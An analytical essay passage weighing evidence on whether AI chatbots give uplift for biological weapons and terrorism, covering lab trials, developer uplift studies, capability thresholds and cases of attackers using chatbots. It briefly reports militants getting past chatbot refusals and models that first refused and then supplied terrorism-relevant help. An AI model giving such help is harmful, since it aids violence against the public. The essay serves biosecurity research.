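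Wrong advice also matters more in a laboratory than on a test, because one wrong step can ruin the whole experiment, while a wrong answer affects only one question. The models' answers were accurate enough to raise test scores but contained mistakes about a step that every participant had to complete.

Chance may explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from each of their ten question-answering participants, while Active Site's main result depended on nine people. But Active Site's laboratory estimates for both the full sequence and a typical task have upper limits of about 2.6-fold, which is still less than a fourfold gain.

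### What each side can take from the trials

The evidence favours sceptics on how much mid-2025 models helped beginners. The models did not detectably help untrained people complete demanding laboratory work, even with the filters off and all materials provided. The same models had beaten most specialists on written tests, so a prediction based on those scores alone would have been badly wrong.

The same trial weakens the sceptics' argument that such work depends on tacit knowledge that only an apprenticeship can teach. Five of 76 people completed the whole sequence in two months of half-days, with no teacher or chatbot. They were brighter than average and had an excellent laboratory, and the virus they made was easier to produce than a dangerous one. Still, if some beginners can learn such work from websites and videos, protection has to come mainly from the difficulty of getting materials,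 the rarity of people who intend harm, and the chance of detection.

People who compare chatbots to teachers can cite the faster progress with the cells, the steady lead at the smaller steps and the large gains on written problems. They can also argue that many of the failures came from model mistakes that developers can fix. But the trials don't show that a chatbot has already turned novices into competent virologists. The fourfold figure measures answers to questions, so it isn't an estimate of how much more likely an attack has become.

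The models' advantage ranged from very large to none across the two trials, which fits the view that the effect depends on the task. The trials provide less evidence about how the effect depends on the user, because neither included trained scientists, whose skill might let them use a model's advice better.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much the laboratory result changes the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the results came out. The virologists overestimated the novices most, predicting a median of 30% completion without models and 40% with them. The people with strong forecasting records were closest, at 8% and 16%.

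After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak caused by people, accidentally or deliberately, in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people finished with models and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. This imagined fivefold gain in the laboratory raised their estimate to only about twice the original 0.3%, presumably because an attacker would still face the obstacles that the trial left out.

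### Waiting for a trial of newer models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Reflection's trial of Beam used current models but tested only written plans. The forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would finish in a 2026 repeat of Active Site's trial, rising to 11% by 2030.

This forecast may be too low. The forecasters made it before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often bad advice, and not just bad technique, had stopped people. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they are much better at answering the badly worded questions that beginners ask. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial could find a larger gain. Even with accurate advice, novices would still have to do the manual work themselves, and more than half of the people who had a workable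 plan for the DNA task failed anyway.

A repeat would also need more people or easier tasks. If 6.6% of novices finish without a model and 12% finish with one, a trial using the same one-sided test needs about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, so even a quick study covers models that newer ones are already replacing. The co-author writing for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, and using them to check whether the faster written tests still predict anything.

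Even a large new trial of the same design wouldn't test an increasingly practical route, in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment and then pays a commercial laboratory to have trained staff or robots carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls testing this route the next important experiment, because outsourcing would largely remove the physical barriers that stopped most of Active Site's participants. The novice would then need a good plan, which models already help novices write, and a laboratory that didn't ask what the work was for.

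## What is known about trained scientists using AI

Most uplift trials have recruited beginners, but in the risk-chain example, people with some or a lot of training accounted for about 90% of the added successes. Nearly all the evidence about trained people comes from AI companies' tests of their own models.

### Who has most to gain

Trained people ask better questions than novices, catch more wrong answers and already know how to use the equipment. A chatbot should therefore be most useful to people who have the manual skill but lack some of the knowledge. Scientists in neighbouring fields fit that description, and Chan and colleagues expect them to use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

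In an invented example, a harmless research project takes both specialised knowledge and skill at the bench, and a model improves only the knowledge.

| Invented figures | Chance of having the knowledge, without → with a model | Chance of having the bench skill | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% → 50% | 10% | 0.5% → 5% | 4.5 points |
| Scientist from a neighbouring field | 20% → 60% | 80% | 16% → 48% | 32 points |
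| Specialist | 90% → 95% | 90% | 81% → 85.5% | 4.5 points |

With AI, a novice's chance of success rises tenfold and that of a scientist in a neighbouring field rises threefold, but the scientist gains seven times as many percentage points. A specialist gains little because they had little left to learn.

Some people think AI is less dangerous when the person using it is a specialist. Anthropic assumes that experts can already work out credible ways to cause a catastrophe, so it judges its models mainly by how much they add to that ability. There are also few specialists, and most work in laboratories where supervisors, colleagues and stock records make a strange project hard to hide.

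That last protection has limits. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom Amodei names in connection with the 2001 anthrax attacks, also had colleagues. A chatbot could also weaken the protection, because a scientist who once had to ask a colleague an odd question can now ask it in private.

### Plans written by biologists

OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had some training in biology. In each group, some people used only the internet and others also had GPT-4. Graders scored their written answers out of ten for accuracy and completeness. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

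The experts gained at least twice as much as the students on both measures, which is consistent with expertise raising uplift. But the gains were small and not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain the pattern. GPT-4 is also many generations old now.

Anthropic has since used a harder test. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology, using a published method. The marking scheme had 96 points and included 18 critical steps, a mistake in any one of which would make the procedure fail.

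In the 2025 trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as eleven people with only the internet. In the 2026 trial, twelve people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the points, compared with 37% for six people with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic also counted critical errors in this trial, and reports that the difference in scores was statistically significant.

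| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Nobody wrote a complete procedure. The best plan from a biologist using Mythos Preview had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable.

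If errors were independent and equally likely at every critical step, an average of 4.3 would mean a 24% chance of a mistake at each one. The chance of a plan with no critical errors would be

0.76¹⁸ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. At the Opus 4.6 group's error rate it would be about 0.03%. On these assumptions, the better model makes a flawless plan some 27 times as likely, but still very unlikely. At Anthropic's bar of 1.8 errors, the chance would be about 15%.

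If a specialist found and repaired four-fifths of the critical errors in plans like those written with Mythos Preview, about 41% of the plans would have none left. The participants left more than four errors in place on average, so a PhD in biology evidently didn't enable them to do this. Esvelt's biologists also had trouble spotting a false claim outside their own specialities.

The model's solo results also suggest that general training adds little. Five plans are too few to show that Mythos Preview did better alone, but if the biologists had been correcting many of its mistakes, their plans should have been clearly better than the model's.

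Comparisons between the trials are less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. A change of schedule or participants might shift the average by a whole error, and the improvement from 5.6 to 4.3 errors is not much larger.

In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The outside graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed, and specialists could see technical gaps in even the best ones. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's idea without pointing out that it wouldn't work, whereas a colleague who knew the subject would probably have said so early on.

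### Generalists and specialists

Anthropic also asks specialists to probe its models and rate the help they get from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, while a 4 means it offers insights that few experts could. More than a dozen specialists tested Mythos Preview. Their median score was 2, and none gave it a 4.

Several of them independently reported that the model helped most with subjects they knew least about. That fits the neighbouring scientist in the example above. But someone who received bad advice without noticing would report the same thing, and one specialist warned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own field.

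Tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 seemed to show the opposite. Anthropic reported that the model performed better on scientific tasks when its user had more expertise, although people without expertise also did better with it than with the internet alone. Both findings can be true if experts get better answers but outsiders have more to learn from theirs.

A harmless exercise tested this more directly. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three specialised in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. All six pairs could use Mythos 5.

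Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance about 20% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the generalists were better. But it would be surprising if the specialists had a large advantage.

Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams' 16 hours is about two working days, which implies that they worked roughly 36 times as fast. But that figure depends on the graders' guess, because no team did the task without the model.

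Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists noticed a drawback in one approach that the model hadn't mentioned. In Anthropic's other tests of the model, people who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Some of these errors were in scale, by a factor of ten or more, and some figures turned out to be guesses.

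In the November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2, the model saved teams a lot of time, but their plans were poor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. One of the two scenarios was about viruses that infect only bacteria, and the highest-rated report overall came from a team with expertise in those viruses.

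Thirteen of the 16 participants in that scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but none of them tried to do the task without it. Even if the model speeds up planning, an expert could lose more time testing an unworkable idea than the model saved.

### The missing laboratory trial

All these tests end with a written document. Anthropic warns that even a perfect procedure would be far from successful laboratory work, because the procedure in its virology trial is hard for experts to carry out. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial comparing the wet-lab results of trained scientists given a model with those of similar scientists working without one.

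The nearest evidence comes from demonstrations. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating AI agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that people with some laboratory training can put a model's advice into practice, but not how many would have succeeded with published instructions and a helpful supervisor instead.

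A proper trial would be expensive, partly because experts already succeed at many ordinary tasks. If 60% of them could complete a difficult procedure without a model and 75% could with one, researchers would need about 150 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could probably use fewer if they measured how long the work took, which would also test the claim that experts mostly gain speed.

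The written tests have other weaknesses. Developers choose the tasks, recruit the participants and decide what to publish. They have a commercial reason to find their models safe enough to sell, though they may also want to advertise how capable the models are. The panels are small, and their members can disagree sharply. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

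Most participants in Anthropic's trials also used versions of the models without the usual refusals. This is sensible for a safety test, since safeguards can fail. Their results therefore show what the models can do, but a member of the public would get much less help from the released versions. People who quote the results as evidence about an ordinary chatbot are overstating them.

### When a robot does the bench work

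A model can also contribute directly to laboratory research, with people mainly carrying out the experiments it proposes. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a routine method for copying DNA. The researchers chose a harmless system and gave the model no scientific guidance. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time, scientists tested them, and the model received the results before proposing the next round. After five rounds on one stage of the method and one round on another, the researchers recovered 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

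The model improved the first stage 2.6-fold by combining two proteins in a way the researchers believed was new. Most of the gain came from the other stage, which improved 36-fold after a simple change in how people handled the cells. Scientists usually avoid this handling because they consider the cells fragile. A model that tries what people have learned to avoid may sometimes show that a precaution was stricter than necessary.

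The 79-fold figure compares the new method with the old one. It is not an estimate of uplift, because no human expert had the same number of attempts to improve the method without GPT-5. Several promising variations did worse when the researchers retested them. OpenAI didn't expect the new version of the first stage to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes.

The project also tested a robot that carries out laboratory work from plain English instructions. The robot ran the standard method and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improved version gave 2.39 times as many bacterial colonies as the standard one when people did the work, and 2.13 times as many when the robot did. The robot therefore showed the improvement nearly as well as people did, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies overall.

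Other systems have done better on particular tasks. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot, run by AI agents, that looked after living cells about as well as people did. Keeping cells alive was also one of the tasks in Active Site's trial of novices.

Robots would change the need for hands more than the need for judgement. In an invented example, a harmless project requires a good plan, competent bench work and the ability to interpret the results. With a model's help, a novice has a 60% chance of a good plan, a 20% chance of doing the bench work properly and a 30% chance of interpreting the results correctly. The overall chance of success is

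0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036.

A robot that does the bench work properly 80% of the time raises the chance of success to about 14%, four times as high as without it. An expert with chances of 90%, 90% and 80% would succeed 65% of the time without the robot. Using it would not make the expert more reliable, but would allow many more experiments.

On these numbers, robots would narrow the gap between novices and experts but not close it. They could narrow it further if models also learned to interpret results, which OpenAI has begun to test. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), in one new test a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. A simulation can test the model's decisions, but it leaves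 out much of what goes wrong with real equipment.

Models already do some design work with little human help. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and 35.1% of its designs worked when it focused on one target at a time. Anthropic expects expert protein designers to get better results by guiding the model, but the solo results in the virology trial are a reason to test that prediction.

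Automation could also create a new opportunity to stop misuse, because companies that run robotic laboratories for customers can screen those customers, much as DNA suppliers do. This screening would not cover scientists who own their robots.

### From test results to safeguards

Developers use this kind of evidence to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

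Anthropic uses specialists' ratings to help decide whether a model has reached CB-1 or CB-2. For Mythos Preview, it treated a median score of 2 out of 4 as a meaningful sign of CB-1. It would have seen a plausible sign of CB-2 if at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, had given the model a 4. Automated tests also provide evidence, but some can no longer show that a model is safe. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, far above the expert average that Anthropic uses as its benchmark.

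In April 2026, a model met the definition of CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, simply because they made such teams more productive. By September, the definition had changed to require that a model stand in for the scarce specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit.

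The new wording is clearer, and a threshold that every useful research tool crosses wouldn't be much use. But under this wording, a model could make skilled people much faster without reaching CB-2, as long as it couldn't replace the rarest of them. If AI mainly makes experts faster, the threshold leaves out much of its effect on them.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold but still restricted access to its abilities in *dual-use* biology, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. The company applied the same expanded safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

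These restrictions mainly affect trained people, because they are the ones who ask specialised questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed Fable 5 in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

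An attacker's questions can look like ordinary biology, as 1a3orn argued, so Anthropic also checks who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use the less restricted Mythos. According to R&D World, access was previously by invitation only, under a programme Anthropic developed with the US government. These checks make it harder for an outsider to pose as a scientist, but an insider may pass them all.

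Other developers have also acted on incomplete evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level of biological risk under its own rules, and increased its testing in advance. It was particularly concerned that they could help novices. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could provide such help. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduced "tracked" levels, which trigger assessment and protective measures before a model reaches a critical level.

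Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Developers face a similar choice, and in 2025 several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

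The case for acting early is strongest where a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with releasing a model's weights, and where the harm would be too rare and too large to learn from by experience. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. Waiting for a catastrophic attack to provide that data would be unacceptable. But caution also hinders legitimate research, and nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented.

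Acting early also depends on noticing when a model has become much more dangerous. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without stating which results would have changed its decision. He expects that someone will eventually find out how to get around the models' recurring weaknesses, and he doubts that the company's current tests will catch this in advance.

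## What attackers have done with chatbots

Police and prosecutors have linked chatbots to several attacks since the start of 2025. In each case, it matters whether the attacker used a chatbot, whether it supplied anything the attacker lacked, and whether it changed what happened. The public record usually establishes only the first. The Justice Department had a similar problem in 1997, when it could show that bombers owned manuals but seldom that they had needed them.

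### Two bombings in 2025

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier, had killed himself just before the blast, and nobody else died. Six days later, police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT*, 2025). Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had given Livelsberger only information that was already public (Catalini, *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, 2025).

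It is much less clear whether he needed the help. A Special Forces soldier may already know a good deal about explosives, or know whom to ask. The chatbot may have saved him an evening of searching or corrected a mistake that would have stopped him, and outsiders can't tell which. A 78-page police report in November 2025 gave few new details, according to Fox News. By then the Department of War had classified the manifesto on his phone, and the federal government had taken over the investigation. A summary of the report on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, says he bought what he needed in the days before the attack, so getting materials doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle.

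In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who set it off and injured four other people. Federal investigators said in a criminal complaint that he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The complaint accused another man of supplying him with materials. That man died in custody in June, so no trial tested the evidence. If the accusation was true, the bomber also had a human helper, who gave him materials that a chatbot couldn't supply.

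### Knives, guns and poison

In several later cases, the weapon needed no technical knowledge. A 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after using a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. If the chatbot made a difference, it probably helped the attacker turn a grievance into a plan or kept him interested in it.

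In a lawsuit over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a badly wounded child alleges that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as a counsellor and trusted confidant. The family also alleges that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning a mass-casualty attack and did nothing. No court had ruled on these allegations when Security Management described the suit. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting, but the attacker kept using the chatbot. The company said the activity it saw had not shown the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led it to call the police.

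So the first question has a fairly clear answer in Tumbler Ridge, and the dispute is mostly about what the company knew.

A plot in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to the cases that worry biosecurity specialists, because the weapon was difficult to make. In November 2025 the state's anti-terrorism police arrested a doctor and two younger men who were allegedly trying to produce a poison under the direction of an Islamic State handler. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a private company's assessment that the doctor did his research using ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the poison.

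This case is weak evidence that chatbots don't help much. A medically trained man with a chatbot had still not succeeded when the police stopped him, but nobody can say whether he would have in another six months. Failure is also the normal result with this poison. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving it since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced crude material. His failure would therefore be unsurprising however much the chatbot helped.

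| Case | Was a chatbot used? | Did it supply something missing? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Yes, according to police | Unknown; he had military training | Unknown |
| Palm Springs | Yes, according to a criminal complaint | Unknown; he allegedly had a human helper | Unknown |
| Finland | Yes, for a manifesto and a plan | Not the skill to use a knife; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
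| Tumbler Ridge | Yes; OpenAI banned an account | Alleged in a lawsuit | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| Gujarat | Yes, according to a private assessment | Unknown; he also used search engines | He had made no usable poison when police arrested him |

### Why the number of cases keeps growing

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, lists publicly known attacks and plots in which, by its account, terrorists or others planning mass violence got practical help from AI. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to the group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). A year earlier, the best-known case in Britain was still that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after discussing his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot.

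The increase is real, but it would have happened even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Suppose 200 people attempt attacks each year, whatever tools they have. If 5% use chatbots, investigators can find at most ten cases. If chatbots become common enough that 40% use them, investigators can find up to 80, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. The number of deaths "linked to" AI would rise in the same way.

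Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW (*Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026) that there will probably be many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but not necessarily many more attacks because of it. To tell whether AI made the difference, an analyst would have to compare plotters who used chatbots with similar plotters who didn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who consult a chatbot may be more careful planners anyway.

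### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed account of AI use by an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher who has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, on July 10, 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of the two rival factions that grew out of Boko Haram. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. The interviewees included former commanders as well as fighters.

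They said both factions had set up special units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. The factions used six well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command. Former members described using AI to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users found ways to get answers anyway.

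Much of this supports the comparison with a teacher. In an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the internet and experienced commanders had long helped jihadists, and that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told her: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

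The motorcycle story suggests that the fighter was too optimistic. ISWAP wanted its men to jump over the army's defensive trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen riders do in a film, and asked a chatbot how. The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said they could do it the next time they attacked. The chatbot may well have explained the jump correctly, but the riders still had to practise it. ISWAP could also continue training after 18 deaths, while a lone attacker's plan would end with the first fatal mistake.

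Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives linked to Islamic State travelled to ISWAP's camps to teach selected commanders to use chatbots, with laptops and a projector. One session had some 30 to 50 people. The militants in Kenney's 2010 study went to camps because websites couldn't teach them enough, and ISWAP apparently thought its commanders also needed teaching in person, even though chatbots are designed for anyone to use. The training may have been partly about how to deal with refusals, but it still suggests that a novice working alone would get less out of the same software.

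### What the fighters could not know

Juelich's interviews are good evidence on the first question. Members of two hostile factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts of who used AI and for what. They are unlikely to have all invented the same kind of unit.

The second and third questions are harder to answer from memory. Former members said AI had made their bombs more powerful, but the factions also had experienced bomb-makers and foreign advisers. Someone who remembers an improvement after a chatbot conversation can't easily tell how much of it came from the chatbot, from the colleague who checked the answer, or from later practice.

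One of the clearest claims of a benefit comes from a former fighter, who said his group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. That may be true, but commanders who have just lost 60 men have good reason to try smaller units without anyone's advice, and armed groups used small units long before chatbots. The same leaders had also invested in AI and valued it highly, which might have made everyone around them quicker to give it credit.

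According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Press accounts disagree about when Juelich held the interviews (France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the last one to mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026), but the AI use they describe took place mostly in 2023 and 2024. Since then, models have become much more capable and at least some safeguards have become stronger, so a similar group today could get more or less help than the factions did.

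Some former members said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its actual use of AI remained conventional. Juelich thinks the public discussion of AI and terrorism pays too much attention to chemical and biological weapons and too little to everyday help of this kind, which Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, calls "operational assistance". The figures in Juelich's own study seem to support this view. A faction that fights every week can gain a lot from many small improvements, even if none of them would look alarming in a test designed to assess pandemic risk.

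### A benchmark that grades answers

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the results of a test of how readily chatbots would give such help. It put almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models. Around a third of the responses gave help that the organisation judged usable and better than what a person could easily find with a web search. The models refused completely in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began by refusing and then supplied the material.

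Assuming that no complete refusal counted as usable, the graders thought an attacker could use about three-quarters of the other responses.

The models refused about 80% of the questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Developers have evidently trained their models hardest to refuse questions about the most recognisable danger. The low refusal rate for knives may matter little, since knife attackers rarely lack knowledge, but it matters more for chemical weapons, where knowledge is at least one of the obstacles.

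The benchmark uses web search as its baseline, but it grades written answers. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and no comparison group attempted the same tasks with a search engine, so the "uplift" it reports is a grader's opinion of an answer. Active Site's trial showed that scores on written tests can be poor predictors of what people finish in a laboratory. A grader may also miss a mistake that would show only when somebody followed the instructions.

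The test could also understate the help available. It covered 26 of the 151 uses the organisation has identified, and it used single questions in English. That leaves out follow-up questions, which a chatbot can answer and a manual can't. The organisation can therefore reasonably call its result a conservative estimate of how often models provide harmful text, but it may not be a conservative estimate of the danger.

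An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN has the same limit. Researchers posed as users who showed an interest in violence, and eight of ten popular chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management. Claude did comparatively well in both tests, which at least shows that a developer can make a general chatbot refuse much more often than its rivals.

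### The case for calling it experimental

Many terrorism scholars accept that attackers use AI but doubt that it has changed much. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, say terrorists continue to "experiment" with new technologies, and warn against assuming that a technology determines what people do with it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effects will accumulate gradually, and notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A group with little money has to compare any new method with ones it knows will work, and its members are not usually scientists or engineers.

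Graig Klein of Leiden University thinks AI has created no new forms of terrorism but makes existing tactics more effective, according to the university's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). He told France 24 that Juelich's interviews supported his own early findings. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists, but she thought it could speed up the process by flattering a belief someone already held.

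Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with sceptics that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he argues that models change how quickly and easily people find it, and that a "bomb-making coach" is very different from a bomb-making manual.

Juelich's study weakens the sceptical view that groups are only experimenting with AI, because some keep special units, pay for subscriptions and bring in foreign trainers. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reaches a similar view, based on her study and an analysis of plots in 2025. The claim that AI has so far mostly improved familiar methods still holds, because nearly all the known cases involve bombs, guns, knives and ordinary tactics.

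### Why the missing catastrophe proves little

No publicly known attacker has used a chatbot to help kill large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", as quoted in LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used*. At the time, he knew of only one case of a chatbot discussing a planned attack.

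Four years is too short a time to tell. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Take an invented chance of 1% a year for a catastrophic attack without chatbots, and suppose that chatbots either leave it unchanged or triple it. The chance of four years without an attack is

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 if chatbots make no difference, and
0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89 if they triple the danger.

After four quiet years, someone who began by thinking it equally likely that chatbots had tripled the danger or left it unchanged should now put the chance that they tripled it at 48%. If the possibility were instead a tenfold increase, to 10% a year, there would still have been a 66% chance of four quiet years, and the same person's estimate would have fallen only to about 41%.

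The real evidence is weaker than that because chatbots were not equally capable throughout the four years. Models that outscore most virologists on written tests appeared only in 2025. Preparing a difficult weapon might also take years, so an attacker who began with one of those models might not have finished yet.

People who think the danger is high can't take much from the quiet years either. They may credit safeguards, but the same record would result if the work was too hard or if hardly anyone wanted to do it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a reason why few groups might want to. Those that depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy risk losing that support through indiscriminate mass killing. This restraint would not apply to a loner without supporters.

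A single catastrophic attack would not settle whether chatbots help attackers. If 40% of attackers use chatbots for all sorts of things, there is a 40% chance that the police would find conversations on the attacker's computer even if the chatbot had contributed nothing. Investigators would still have to work out what the attacker knew beforehand and where the decisive help came from.

Anyone studying attackers' use of chatbots would have better records than anyone had for the manuals. Nobody could count the people who read the *Cookbook*, tried something and gave up, but a company that hosts a chatbot may have the conversations of users who did the same, including the questions they asked when they got stuck. Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared officials and representatives of AI companies could combine such records with secret intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.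 The centre could begin to show how many people tried and what stopped them, but it would miss those who run open-weight models on their own computers.
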